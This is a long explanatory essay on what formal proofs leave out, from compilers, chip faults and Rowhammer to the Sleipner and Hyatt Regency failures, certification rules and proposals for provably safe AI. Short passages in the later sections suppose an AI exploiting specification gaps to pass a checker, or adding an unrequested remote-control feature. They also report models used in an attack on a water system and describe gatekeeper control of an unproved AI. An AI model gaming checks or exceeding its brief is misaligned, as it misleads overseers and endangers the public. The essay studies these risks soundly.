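The compiler is missing from seL4's list because the project checks its output. A separate tool proves that the compiled instructions do the same as the C code, much as equivalence checking compares a chip's gates with its description. If the compiler makes a mistake, the comparison fails. According to *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021), this also protects against a tampered compiler and against differences in how compiler writers and kernel developers understand the rules of C. The tool relies partly on automatic solvers, which the seL4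 team considers less dependable than the proof assistant it uses for the rest.

Engineers can also prove their theorem directly about the machine code, as the security company Zellic did in the x86 proof that Leip describes. The theorem covers the program from launch to exit, so a bug the compiler introduced anywhere in those instructions would make the proof fail.

This approach makes the proof harder, because it must cover whatever code the machine actually runs. For example, the standard C library compares two pieces of text at start-up. A simple RISC-V version of that comparison function, from another library, has 14 instructions, including 4 jumps. The x86 version that the standard library selects for a modern processor has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, because it is heavily optimised. People are unlikely to attempt many such proofs by hand, but AI may make the approach practical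 for ordinary programs.

The x86 theorem still assumes a particular processor model, an operating system that gives the program the memory it requests, and no outside interference. It also allows the program to crash during the library's start-up, before the programmer's own code has run. For the tank, the theorem would need to rule out this crash, because the controller couldn't stop the pump if it never started.

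### Does the processor match its model?

Without the compiler, the proof depends more directly on a model of the processor. People usually write that model from the manufacturer's manual, which for x86 runs to thousands of pages. The model or the manual could be wrong, or the chip could behave differently from both.

The standard way to check a formal model of a processor is to run the same instruction with the same values on the model and on a real chip, then compare the results. Dasgupta, Park and colleagues (2019) ran more than 7,000 test cases this way on their x86 model, which covered over 3,000 instruction variants. They found mistakes in the x86 manual and in earlier formal models. Anthropic reports that Claude found errors in documentation and faults in processors while working on an x86 model.

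In 2023, Google researchers disclosed Reptar, a fault that made some recent Intel processors behave differently from their manual. An x86 instruction can begin with a redundant prefix, which the processor ignores according to the manual. On the affected processors, such a prefix before a certain copying instruction could make the processor jump to the wrong place or crash the whole machine. A model based on the manual would have predicted an ordinary copy. Intel fixed the fault by updating the processor's internal software.

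Reptar affected every chip of certain designs, but a single chip can also be defective. In "Silent Data Corruptions at Scale" (2021), Harish Dixit and colleagues at Facebook describe a processor in which one core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, though it got 1.1⁵² right. A program used this calculation to work out file sizes, so some files disappeared without any error message. No proof about the processor's design could have predicted this, since thousands of healthy chips had the same design. Operators have to test each core, and keep testing it because defects can develop with age.

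### Timing, voltage and ageing

A chip's register-transfer description assumes that every signal reaches its destination before the next clock tick. Suppose the clock in the tank's controller ticks every 10 nanoseconds, and the slowest signal takes 9.5 nanoseconds to pass through its gates. The design then works with half a nanosecond to spare.

When many gates switch at once, they draw a burst of current and the supply voltage dips. Gates switch more slowly at a lower voltage. If the dip increases delays by 6%, a signal that normally takes 9.5 nanoseconds takes 10.07 and may arrive too late, so the receiving bit stores an old value. A proof about the chip's description can't rule this out, because the description doesn't include durations.

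Chip designers check timing with a separate tool, static timing analysis, which adds up the delays along every path at the lowest voltage and worst temperature they expect. Like a proof, it covers every path without trying individual inputs. But the delays come from the factory's measurements, and someone has to make sure the real voltage never drops below the assumed minimum.

Transistors also slow down over the years, particularly when they run hot. In 2024 Intel traced crashes in some of its 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors to a clock circuit that aged too quickly at high voltage and temperature. An update prevented further damage but could not repair chips that had already aged, so Intel extended their warranty by two years. Controllers in waterworks often stay in service for decades, so a generous timing margin matters more there than in a desktop computer.

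### Radiation and flipped bits

A neutron from cosmic radiation can leave enough charge in a chip to flip a stored bit. A level reading of 290 is 256 + 32 + 2 in binary, so if the bit for 256 flips, the reading becomes 34 and the program keeps the pump on, as it was proved to do for a reading of 34.

A flipped bit in a reading lasts only until the next reading arrives, but other flips can do lasting harm. In the arbiter that shared a memory between two circuits, the turn bits `t0` and `t1` swapped values on every tick, and the proof showed that exactly one of them was always 1. If radiation flips the bit that is 0, both become 1, and both circuits can write at once on every tick. If it flips the bit that is 1, both become 0, and neither circuit gets a turn. Swapping two equal bits changes nothing, so either fault lasts until somebody resets the chip.

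The arbiter could avoid this by storing a single bit `t` and giving circuit 0 its turn when `t` is 1 and circuit 1 its turn when `t` is 0. A flip would then make one circuit wait an extra tick, after which turns would alternate normally. Both designs are correct as long as no bit flips, so an ordinary proof would not show that one is better. An engineer can let the model flip one bit at any moment and use a model checker to test whether the arbiter always recovers. The single-bit design would pass, and the checker would give a counterexample for the original.

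For larger memories, designers add check bits. A common scheme adds 8 bits to every 64, enough to correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. Many safety controllers also run two processors side by side and stop safely if their results differ.

### Rowhammer

Radiation flips bits at random, but people can also write software that flips them deliberately. A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electric charge, in rows packed closely together, and refreshes the charges several times a second before they leak away. In "Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them" (2014), Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading one row makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. In some memory modules, about 139,000 accesses between two refreshes were enough to flip a bit. The researchers found this fault, now known as Rowhammer, in 110 of the 129 modules they tested.

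The following year, researchers at Google used it in a program with no special privileges to take control of a Linux computer. The program read only its own memory, which it was allowed to do, but those reads flipped bits in memory belonging to the operating system.

An operating-system kernel like seL4 comes with a proof that one program cannot change another's memory without permission. The Rowhammer attack violates the proof's assumption that memory keeps its contents, but it does not contradict any step of the proof, because each instruction still does what the manual describes. Check bits make the attack harder, though researchers have found ways around them on some machines. A water company could avoid much of the risk by not running software from outsiders on the controller.

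### Sleipner A

For a structure, the layers between proof and reality are the simulation, the drawings, the materials and the construction. Sleipner A, a gas platform for the Norwegian North Sea, failed because of a flawed simulation. Its concrete base consisted of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, workers were lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger when a wall cracked at a depth of about 65 m. Water poured in faster than the pumps could remove it. The crew escaped, but the base sank and was destroyed.

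The wall was next to one of the triangular gaps between cells. These gaps were open to the sea, so the water in them pressed against the walls. At 65 m, seawater pushes with about 650 kN on every square metre. Suppose a wall is 4 m wide between its supports, and consider a horizontal strip 1 m high. As with the steel beam on its two walls, each end has to carry half of the load:

650 × 4 / 2 = 1,300 kN

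This is the shear force, which pushes the wall to slide past its support. "The Sleipner Platform Accident" (1994), by Bernt Jakobsen and Finn Rosendahl, reports that the engineers' finite-element analysis underestimated the shear at the supports by about 45%. For the example wall, the analysis would have given about 715 kN. Some pieces of the model were awkwardly shaped, and the software that processed the results estimated the force at the end of the wall from stresses further in. The designers then put too little steel reinforcement in the corners.

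Even if a proof assistant had confirmed that the program solved its equations, Ku = f, the base would still have sunk. The equations described a crude version of the wall, and the error arose in calculating the force at the support from their solution.

### Mesh checks, error bounds and hand calculations

Engineers look for this kind of error by repeating the analysis with smaller pieces. Suppose that halving their size raises the shear in the example wall from 715 to 1,008 kN, and halving it again gives 1,154 kN. The second increase, 146 kN, is about half the first, 293 kN. If this pattern continues with each further halving, the remaining increases will total another 146 kN, which suggests a true value of about 1,300 kN. A change this large is a clear reason not to trust the original figure.

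Such a mesh check is good evidence but not a guarantee, because the increases do not always shrink so regularly, especially near sharp corners. An error bound is stronger because it is a calculated limit on how far the program's answer can be from the exact solution of the underlying equations. If the program gave 1,154 kN and a bound of 160 kN, the designer could safely plan for 1,314 kN.

The hand calculation above is cruder than either method, but it would also have exposed the error, because the forces at the two ends must add up to the load however the model divides the wall. Michael Collins and colleagues write in "The Failure of an Offshore Platform" (1997) that engineers designed the replacement base largely with hand calculations because they could not wait for new computer results.

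All of these checks test whether the calculation is accurate. They would not reveal a load that the engineers left out, as on the Millennium Bridge, or a difference between the drawing and the finished structure.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed during a dance, killing 114 people. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original drawing, long steel rods ran from the ceiling through the beams of the upper walkway to the lower one, and a nut on the rod supported each beam.

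A continuous rod would have needed a screw thread along much of its length, so that workers could turn the nut up to the fourth floor. To avoid this, the steel fabricator proposed two shorter rods. One connected the ceiling to the upper beam, and the other hung the lower walkway from that beam. The engineers' office approved the change without calculating its effect.

If P is the weight that one walkway puts on each connection, the two versions compare as follows:

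| | Original drawing | As built |
|---|---|---|
| Pull on the rod above the upper beam | 2P | 2P |
| Load on the nut under the upper beam | P | 2P |
| Strength as a share of what the building code required | about 60% | about 30% |

In the original version, the lower walkway hung from the rod, and the upper beam supported only its own walkway. In the version workers built, the upper beam also carried the lower walkway. The rods were strong enough, but the nuts pulled through the beams. The shares in the last row are from the US National Bureau of Standards investigation (1982), which found that even the original connection would have violated the building code.

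A theorem about the original rods and beams would not have applied to the version built in the Kansas City lobby, and nobody had properly calculated the connection in either version. Software could help with such design changes, since a computer can recheck a revised design in seconds and block the release of drawings that differ from the proved version. But the software would have to represent every nut and weld, and the AI systems that design whole buildings do not yet work at that level of detail.

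### Inspection and load tests

Inspectors also have to compare the finished structure with the drawings. They measure the parts, examine welds with ultrasound and crush samples of the concrete. A load test then checks how the parts work together. For the 6 m steel beam, engineers could place about 9 tonnes of water on the floor to imitate the full variable load of 15 kN per metre. According to the formula, the beam will sag a further 14.4 mm.

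If the beam sags by 21 mm, the crew may have installed an IPE 270, the next size down. If it sags by only 10 mm, the walls probably hold its ends more firmly than assumed in the calculation. Either result would show a difference between the model and the building that checking the model alone could not reveal.

Lowering the Sleipner base into the fjord was in effect also a load test. The owners lost the base, but they had not yet installed the deck, where about 200 people were to live.

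A load test can also give false reassurance. Suppose the supplier delivers the right size of beam in a weaker steel, S235 instead of S355. The two steels are equally stiff, so the beam sags by the predicted 14.4 mm. The full unfactored load produces a bending moment of 112.5 kNm, and the weaker beam can resist about 148 kNm, so it passes. But the building code requires a resistance of 162 kNm, and the theorem about the beam's bending relied on a resistance of 223 kNm. An inspector would have to check the steelworks' certificate or pull a sample of the steel until it yields to discover the substitution.

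## What do regulators and engineers require besides a proof?

Before a railway or a nuclear plant can use a formally verified program, a regulator or an independent assessor usually has to accept the evidence for it. They judge the evidence against published standards, under which a proof can replace certain tests but other tests, reviews and records are still required. For a building, a licensed engineer also takes personal responsibility for the design.

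### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

Aircraft makers mostly follow DO-178C, a standard that ranks software from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level E, where it would not affect safety. The standard has a supplement on formal methods, DO-333, and a companion document on software tools, DO-330. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts all three as one way to satisfy US rules. It does not allow companies to use DO-333 alone, so a company that proves its program correct must still meet DO-178C's objectives for planning, reviews and control of changes.

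Engineers following DO-178C write high-level requirements for the whole program and low-level requirements for each function, then test the program against both. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements and decisions that the tests exercise. Low coverage can reveal a missing test, a missing requirement or code that no requirement calls for. A proof does not run the program, so there is no coverage to measure. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes four checks that DO-333 requires instead. The right-hand column applies them to the water tank.

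| Check in DO-333 | Question for the tank |
|---|---|
| Prove each requirement fully and justify every assumption | Is the sensor really accurate to 5 cm? |
| Show that the requirements cover all inputs and outputs | What should the pump do below 290 cm? |
| Show that outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Does anything except the level reading affect the pump command? |
| Look for code that no requirement calls for | Has somebody added a maintenance mode? |

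The tank's specification would fail the second check because it requires nothing below 290 cm. Software can find a gap like this between the listed cases. But Moy and Ledinot point out that formal methods cannot detect every missing requirement, so people also have to review the list.

On the A380, A350 and A400M, Airbus has replaced some unit tests, which exercise one function at a time, with what it calls unit proof. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as conditions on a C function's inputs and outputs, writes the function, and gives both to a theorem prover. Because the proof covers the C code, Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to check that the proved properties still hold. The high-level requirements remain in ordinary language, so engineers still test the assembled system, including its timing and hardware. Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort than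 unit testing, partly because it made maintenance easier. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) cites industry surveys that found typical savings of 30 to 50%, though Airbus has not published its own figures.

Moy and Ledinot also report that between 1992 and 2013 nobody attributed a death to software developed under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, failing to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it does not cover mistakes in the requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people after the aircraft's software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, as its requirements allowed. DO-178C takes the system's requirements from a separate safety process, and a proof under DO-333 would have checked the software only against those requirements.

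### Industrial controllers and railways

The water company would more likely deal with IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry. It defines four safety integrity levels by how rarely a safety function may fail. For an emergency cut-off that operates less than once a year, level 1 allows up to one failure in ten operations, and level 4 allows fewer than one in 10,000. The standard recommends formal methods at all but the lowest level, according to *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020). A company may choose other techniques if it can justify them.

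These failure limits apply to the whole safety function, including the parts that no software proof covers. Suppose the cut-off switch sticks about once in 100 years and an operator tests it once a year. A stuck switch then goes unnoticed for six months on average, so the chance that it is stuck when needed is roughly

1/100 × 1/2 = 0.5%

Level 2 allows a total of 1%. The switch alone accounts for half of that, so even perfect software could not bring this design up to level 3, which allows 0.1%. The company would need a second switch or much more frequent tests.

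The European railway software standard EN 50128, which EN 50716 replaced in 2023, uses the same four levels. Its 2011 edition "highly recommends" formal proof at the top two levels, and a supplier who leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why. The approved combination for verification at those levels is dynamic testing, functional testing, code coverage and traceability, plus proof, static analysis or an analysis of software errors. A supplier can therefore choose proof over the other two kinds of analysis, but must still test the software unless the assessor accepts a different argument.

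### Paris Metro line 14

Paris Métro Line 14 opened in October 1998 without drivers, so nobody on board could brake if the software let two trains get too close. Matra Transport wrote the safety-critical software with Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method. Engineers turned the written requirements into an abstract mathematical model. They then replaced its parts step by step with more detailed ones, until a tool could translate the result into the programming language Ada.

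At each step, the B tools generated small theorems stating that the new version still did what the previous one required. For example, an abstract model might record the occupied sections of track as a set, and a later version might store one bit for each section. The engineers would have to prove that after every operation, each section's bit is 1 exactly when the section is in the set.

In "Formal Methods in Industry" (2006), Abrial reports that the Météor software involved 115,000 lines of B, 86,000 lines of Ada and 27,800 proofs. Proof tools found about 92% of the proofs automatically, and people needed about seven person-months for the rest. The developers dropped unit tests for this software but kept the later tests of the assembled system and the trains. In "Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project" (1999), Patrick Behm and colleagues report that those tests found no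 bugs in the proved software.

The proofs did not cover the processor, so the trains used a technique that detects calculation errors as they happen. The processor stores each number in a form that follows a fixed arithmetic pattern. In a much simplified version, it might multiply every number by 97, so 290 becomes 28,130. Sums of these numbers are still multiples of 97. If radiation flips one bit, the stored number changes by a power of two, which 97 does not divide, so the result is no longer a multiple of 97 and the train stops. This works well for a metro because a stopped train is usually safe, but an aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state.

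People also had to check that the first B model matched the written requirements. Software of this kind takes a particular line's track layout as data, and the proof assumes that the data satisfy certain rules, so the data had to be checked too. On the San Juan metro, which also used software proved with B, there were about 300 such rules. The prover ran out of memory on about 80 of them, and people spent roughly a month checking these by hand. Michael Leuschel and colleagues showed in "Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models" (2009) that another tool could check all 300 in about 17 minutes and find the same faults. An operator has to repeat this check whenever the track changes, even if the program stays the same.

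### A reactor trip system

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) paid the company Galois to demonstrate how formal methods could support the NRC's reviews. Galois' *HARDENS* is a demonstration reactor trip system that no power station uses. A reactor trip system shuts down a reactor when measurements such as temperature or pressure become dangerous. The table shows the main steps from the written requirements to the hardware.

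| Stage | Form | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | English from the NRC and engineering standards | Review by people |
| Structured requirements | FRET, the NASA tool with fixed sentence patterns | Solvers check that the requirements are consistent and that some system could meet them |
| Model of the system | Cryptol, a language for precise, executable descriptions | Proofs and other checks that the model meets the requirements |
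| Critical components | C programs and Verilog circuits | Proofs that they match the model |
| Processor | A small RISC-V design | Proof against the instruction-set specification |
| Three-core chip | Hardware description | Automatically generated tests |

Suppose a simplified requirement states, "Trip the reactor if at least two of the four pressure channels report danger." If each channel `a` to `d` is 1 for danger and 0 otherwise, the model might define the vote as

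a + b + c + d ≥ 2

A programmer might write it differently:

```
(a && b) || (c && d) || ((a || b) && (c || d))
```

A proof tool can confirm at once that the two versions agree for all 16 combinations of inputs. An assessor can then follow a link from the English sentence to the formula and on to the program. This link, called traceability, matters to a regulator because it shows which requirement each piece of evidence supports.

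Galois generated some components automatically from the model and wrote others by hand, then proved that both kinds do the same thing. Nuclear regulators like to have different versions of a safety system so that one mistake does not disable all of them. The equivalence proof rules out many programming errors but also guarantees that the versions share any mistake in the model. If the model required three votes instead of two, every version would wait too long.

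The project did not include security engineering, although attackers could seriously threaten a reactor's controls. The hardware evidence was also uneven. Galois's project summary calls the three-core chip "formally assured", but the project's repository relies on generated tests for that chip and describes an initial design that the team had not yet built. The formal proof covered the single small processor. Galois presented the finished work to the NRC in an all-day review in October 2022.

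### Tool qualification for AI

Neither project had to decide how to handle a program written by AI. Under DO-330, a tool needs qualification if a company relies on it to replace a required activity without checking its output. A tool that writes level A software, with nobody checking its output, has to meet all 76 objectives of the strictest of five qualification levels. Some of these concern how the tool's developers specified, built and tested it, and it is hard to see how a large language model could meet them. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), a set of draft slides from a Linux Foundation project on safety-critical systems, argues that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

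Under existing aviation rules, a tool needs no qualification if somebody verifies its output independently, according to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020). Companies already use unqualified compilers because they test the compiled program. A company could therefore use an unqualified AI to write the program and a qualified proof checker to verify it. Most checking tools need only the lightest qualification, which has 14 objectives and treats the tool as a black box.

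This arrangement may save less testing than a buyer hopes. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) explains that checking an unqualified generator's source code satisfies some of the review objectives but does not reduce the required tests. To drop a test, the company needs a proof that covers the same requirement under DO-333. If it uses a checking tool's result to skip another activity, that tool needs stricter qualification for the two highest software levels, according to a table in *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards*.

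Large verification tools are difficult to qualify. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* therefore investigated a model checker that produces, for each result, a certificate that a much smaller program can check. Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues, in *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, report that qualifying the small checker alone was feasible. A proof assistant's kernel could serve as the small checker for AI-written proofs.

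Frequent updates are an obstacle, however. *ESBMC* notes that each release that changes a tool's capabilities may require a new qualification. Lean's developers fixed several kernel bugs in the summer of 2026, so a company that had qualified an earlier version would have had to choose between keeping a kernel with known faults and qualifying the new one.

AI authorship also makes traceability more important. An AI asked for a tank controller might add a remote-control feature that nobody requested, and a proof about the 290 cm limit would not necessarily reveal it. Someone has to link each part of the program to a requirement and question any part that has none. AI can propose these links, but a plausible link to the wrong requirement is easy to overlook. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) presents a system in which a language model drafts Java and established engineering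 tools accept or reject it. The paper describes the resulting evidence as "a step toward certification", which seems accurate.

### Does the author's reliability still matter?

A sound checker rejects incorrect programs whatever mistakes the AI makes, but the tests and specifications around the proof may still depend on the AI. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) reports an experiment with 46 faults planted in three small services. The AI that built the services also wrote tests for them, and these missed faults found by a separate AI verifier that started without the builder's conversation or tests. Using a verifier model from a different company did not improve detection. The experiment suggests that a fresh start matters, but with only three services, it is weak evidence that different models never help.

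The framework that Tan published at Queen's University Belfast in October 2026 makes the question more precise. Suppose an AI proposes designs, a sound checker accepts a share p of them, and the existing process handles the rest as well as before. Let q be the existing process's error rate on the accepted cases. Let g be the share of accepted AI designs that meet the specification but not the real requirement. Then

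change in success rate = p × (q − g)

If p is 80%, q is 2% and g is 1%, the new process succeeds 0.8 percentage points more often. If g is 5%, it succeeds 2.4 points less often. The AI's ordinary mistakes only reduce p, because a sound checker rejects code that violates the specification. But g also depends on the AI, since a model trained to get its work accepted may exploit gaps in the specification more often than a careful engineer would, producing code that passes the checker but fails the requirement.

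The formula applies only to work repeated often enough to have a meaningful error rate. A one-off bridge has no such rate, and Tan does not use the formula for the structural trial that follows.

### The wing-spar trial

Tan's framework divides a project into small units of work and decides separately how AI may take part in each. AI output may have to pass an automatic check or get an authorised person's approval. In other units AI only gives advice, or has no role. Tan tried this on the analysis of a 2.4 m aluminium wing spar, the beam that carries the loads in a wing. The project had 17 units:

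| Role of AI | Units |
|---|---|
| AI writes the geometry, and an automatic check accepts or rejects it | 1 |
| AI drafts something, and a person accepts or rejects it | 4 |
| AI advises, and a person decides | 6 |
| Established software does the work without AI | 6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the spar's geometry, without access to the checking software or a reference design. The checker measured the resulting shape, including its outline, holes and stiffeners. The first attempt passed all 23 checks. Nobody had proved the checker correct, but Tan had tested it on 32 cases, including deliberately altered designs that it had to reject. One success is little evidence of how reliably Claude designs spars, but the framework does not depend on that reliability, because a rejected design would have gone back for another attempt or to an engineer.

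The accepted shape then went to ordinary finite-element software. Tan had fixed two conditions for the stress before the run. It had to be below the limit, and it had to change by no more than 5% between a medium mesh of 12,152 pieces and a fine mesh of 47,046. The highest relevant stress in the flange, the outer strip of the beam, rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals:

(246.5 − 182.6) / 246.5 = 25.9%

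The calculated stress was still rising as the mesh pieces got smaller, and the results did not show where it would stop. The software therefore did not pass the stress criteria and referred them for human judgement, even though the spar appeared to have almost half its strength in reserve before the metal yielded at 469 megapascals. The buckling result passed because it had hardly changed between meshes and the spar could carry at least 4.8 times the load, where 1.5 times was required.

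The cause was a gap in the approved rule, which excluded the area around the clamped end, where such calculations often produce misleading peaks, but not the tip, where the load entered the spar. In a later check of the flange away from both ends, the stress changed by only about 0.2%, which suggests that the problem was local to the tip. Tan did not use this result to change the verdict. The best argument for fixing the rules in advance is that an engineer who sees a comfortable margin, 246.5 against 469, will be tempted to choose an exclusion zone that makes the problem disappear.

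The trial was small, and Tan wrote the rules, approved them and made the final judgements. A regulator would expect different people to do at least some of this. Tan does not claim that the spar is safe or that the process saved time.

### The engineer who signs

In the United States, a licensed engineer normally has to seal the drawings of a public building, and is then responsible for the design even if they used software or delegated the calculations. After the Hyatt Regency walkways collapsed in Kansas City, Missouri revoked the licences of Jack Gillum, whose seal was on the drawings, and Daniel Duncan, the project engineer. They argued that steel fabricators customarily designed connections like those in the walkways, but a state appeals court rejected this argument in 1988. An engineer who sealed an AI's faulty connection probably couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the AI.

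Engineering institutions also hold engineers responsible for work they do with AI. The American Society of Civil Engineers' policy "Artificial Intelligence and Engineering Responsibility" (2024) states that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace an engineer's professional judgement. The ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers considered a hypothetical engineer who used AI to draft plans and gave them only a cursory review. The plans left out required safety features. The board found that the engineer had failed to keep proper control of the work, though it did not object to the use of AI.

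A proof could make a proper review easier. For the 6 m steel beam, the engineer could use Lean to check the bending inequality and spend the time saved on sideways buckling, which the theorem does not cover. Signing because "the proof passed" would be the same kind of cursory review that the ethics board criticised.

Software often has no such signatory. Most programmers need no licence, and the US body that sets engineering licence exams dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 because few people took it. If a formally verified tank controller fails, anyone harmed will more likely pursue the supplier or the water company than the person who approved the controller's specification.

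### Does the EU AI Act apply?

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and tests of accuracy. The listed high-risk uses include AI safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

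These duties would probably apply to an AI that decides when to stop the pump, but probably not to one that only wrote the control program. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, whereas the finished controller compares a number with 290. The AI that wrote the controller does infer, but it takes no part in running the waterworks once the company has installed the program.

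The Act's introduction excludes systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons". An AI defined some of this controller's rules, so a literal reader could conclude that the exclusion does not apply. But the controller would still have to meet the Act's main definition of an AI system, which requires inference, and a fixed comparison hardly counts as inference. The answer could change if the company let an AI rewrite the program during operation, for instance to adjust the cut-off level before a storm. The AI would then be helping to run a safety function, even if every new version came with a proof.

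*Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), sets out a plan to apply the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements through aviation law. EASA (2026) also consulted on guidance that for the first time covers "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The guidance is mainly about AI that operates in aircraft and other aviation systems, so DO-178C and its rules on tools still chiefly govern an AI that writes a conventional, proved program.

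Other laws apply regardless of who wrote the program. From 9 December 2026, a new EU product liability directive treats software as a product. People injured by a defective controller can claim compensation from its manufacturer without showing negligence, but they must still show that the defect caused the injury. A proof may help the manufacturer show that the program met its specification, but it will be of little use in court if the specification allowed the tank to overflow.

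## Could whole infrastructure systems be proved safe?

Some researchers want proof to cover much more than a program, a chip or a beam. In "Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro propose building powerful AI, and the machines it could affect, so that both provably meet human requirements. Omohundro has since argued for upgrading all infrastructure this way. Critics answer that mathematics cannot guarantee how the physical world behaves. Their objections are much stronger for bridges, power grids and people than for programs and chips.

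### The case for proving everything

The proposal is mainly meant to stop attackers. Tests can estimate how often a system fails in ordinary use, but an attacker looks for an unusual input that breaks it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to become very good at finding such inputs, so they think only a proof that rules out every attack of a defined kind will be enough.

Events in 2026 support the first half of this argument. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* reports that Mozilla used AI to find and fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Attackers also used Claude and GPT models to try to break into the water infrastructure of Monterrey, Mexico, which serves more than five million people. Galois sells formal verification, and its claim that a proof is "the last patch you need" goes too far, since an attacker can still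 exploit whatever the proof doesn't cover.

Tegmark and Omohundro would put proof checking inside physical devices. The switch for the water tank's pump could contain a small tamper-resistant chip. Any command to start the pump would have to come with a proof that the tank would not overflow, and the chip would check the proof before closing the circuit. The water company would no longer have to trust the AI that sent the command or the network that carried it, but it would still have to trust the level sensor.

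### A world model, a specification and a verifier

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, proposes a general framework with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability of harm, assuming the world model is right. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the world model is a large set of environment assumptions, and the "safety specification" is really a requirement, because it is about water and people rather than a program's outputs.

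The world model has to include uncertainty with known odds and uncertainty without them. Suppose the pump has two emergency switches, each of which sticks 1% of the time, and the company wants the chance that both stick to be at most 0.1%. If they stick independently, the chance is

1% × 1% = 0.01%

and the design passes. But the same flood might corrode both. If the model leaves open how the two failures are related, the verifier has to consider the worst case, in which they always stick together. The chance is then 1%, and the design fails. Assuming independence without evidence would have made the proof easy and the guarantee worthless.

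When an AI controls equipment directly, the verifier may need a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easier to check. Suppose a neural network adjusts the pump every minute to keep the water near 200 cm, and d is the distance from that level. The certificate might be

next d ≤ 0.9 × d + 5

where 5 cm is the most that changes in demand can move the water in a minute. If d is at most 50 now, it is at most 0.9 × 50 + 5 = 50 a minute later, and so on for as long as the inequality holds. The water therefore stays between 150 and 250 cm. The checker has to confirm the inequality for every level in that range, but it doesn't need to know how the network works or who trained it.

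### What Safeguarded AI has built and dropped

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Tegmark and Omohundro's paper among its influences. The programme, which Dalrymple first directed, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper".

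A gatekeeper lets an unproved AI act while a proved system limits what it can do. In the simpler tank from the earlier sections, the sensor errs by up to 5 cm, the water rises by up to 2 cm a second, and the rise ends within 2 seconds of a stop command. Suppose an AI now runs the pump and makes a decision every 10 seconds. The gatekeeper lets the pump run for another 10 seconds only if the water could still stop in time afterwards:

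reading + 5 + 2 × (10 + 2) ≤ 300

The AI can then choose freely up to a reading of 271 cm. Above that, a simple backup controller keeps the pump off. Engineers would need to formally verify only the gatekeeper and the backup.

Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that ARIA cancelled the part that would have developed machine-learning models and moved its £18 million to software tools. It did so because commercial AI had improved faster than expected. ARIA also judged an early international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, and turned to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The tools include a common mathematical language for physical and digital systems, a database that accepts a change only if its proof passes a check, and ways for people to review specifications.

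The thesis mostly describes aims. Its main example of success comes from HACMS, an older programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which software that included the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on a real helicopter. Keystone, a newer project involving Imperial College London and EPFL in Switzerland, had only recently begun when *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) described it. Its researchers want to prove properties of the software that runs language models for many customers at once, such as that one customer's queries cannot leak to another. Ammann lists water and grid control as possible applications, but the first target is software. This is weak evidence that physical guarantees are out of reach, since ARIA gave other reasons for the change, but it means the programme has little to show for bridges or grids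 so far.

### Models that leave things out

Dickson's first objection, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that nobody has a complete model of a physical system. At best, a guarantee would cover "rough approximations" of its behaviour "over short periods of time". Engineers already use such models for bridges, but Dickson thinks the advocates are promising something much stronger.

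Omohundro replied that bridges are a good counterexample, because many have lasted for centuries. Engineers know where their models are valid and design within those limits. Omohundro expects AI to translate the engineering rulebooks into languages such as Lean, so that every design can carry a proof that it follows the rules. Anyone could check that proof without trusting the designer. As the steel beam example showed, such proofs are already feasible for single formulas, but nobody appears to have produced one for a complete structure.

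The reply answers the point about short periods well. But bridges have a good record because of inspections, repairs and honest designers as well as rules. Another participant pointed out that someone who wanted a bridge to collapse could probably design one that followed every rule. The *Vibe Building* search produced faulty designs although nobody intended them to be faulty, because the designs only had to pass the search's own checks.

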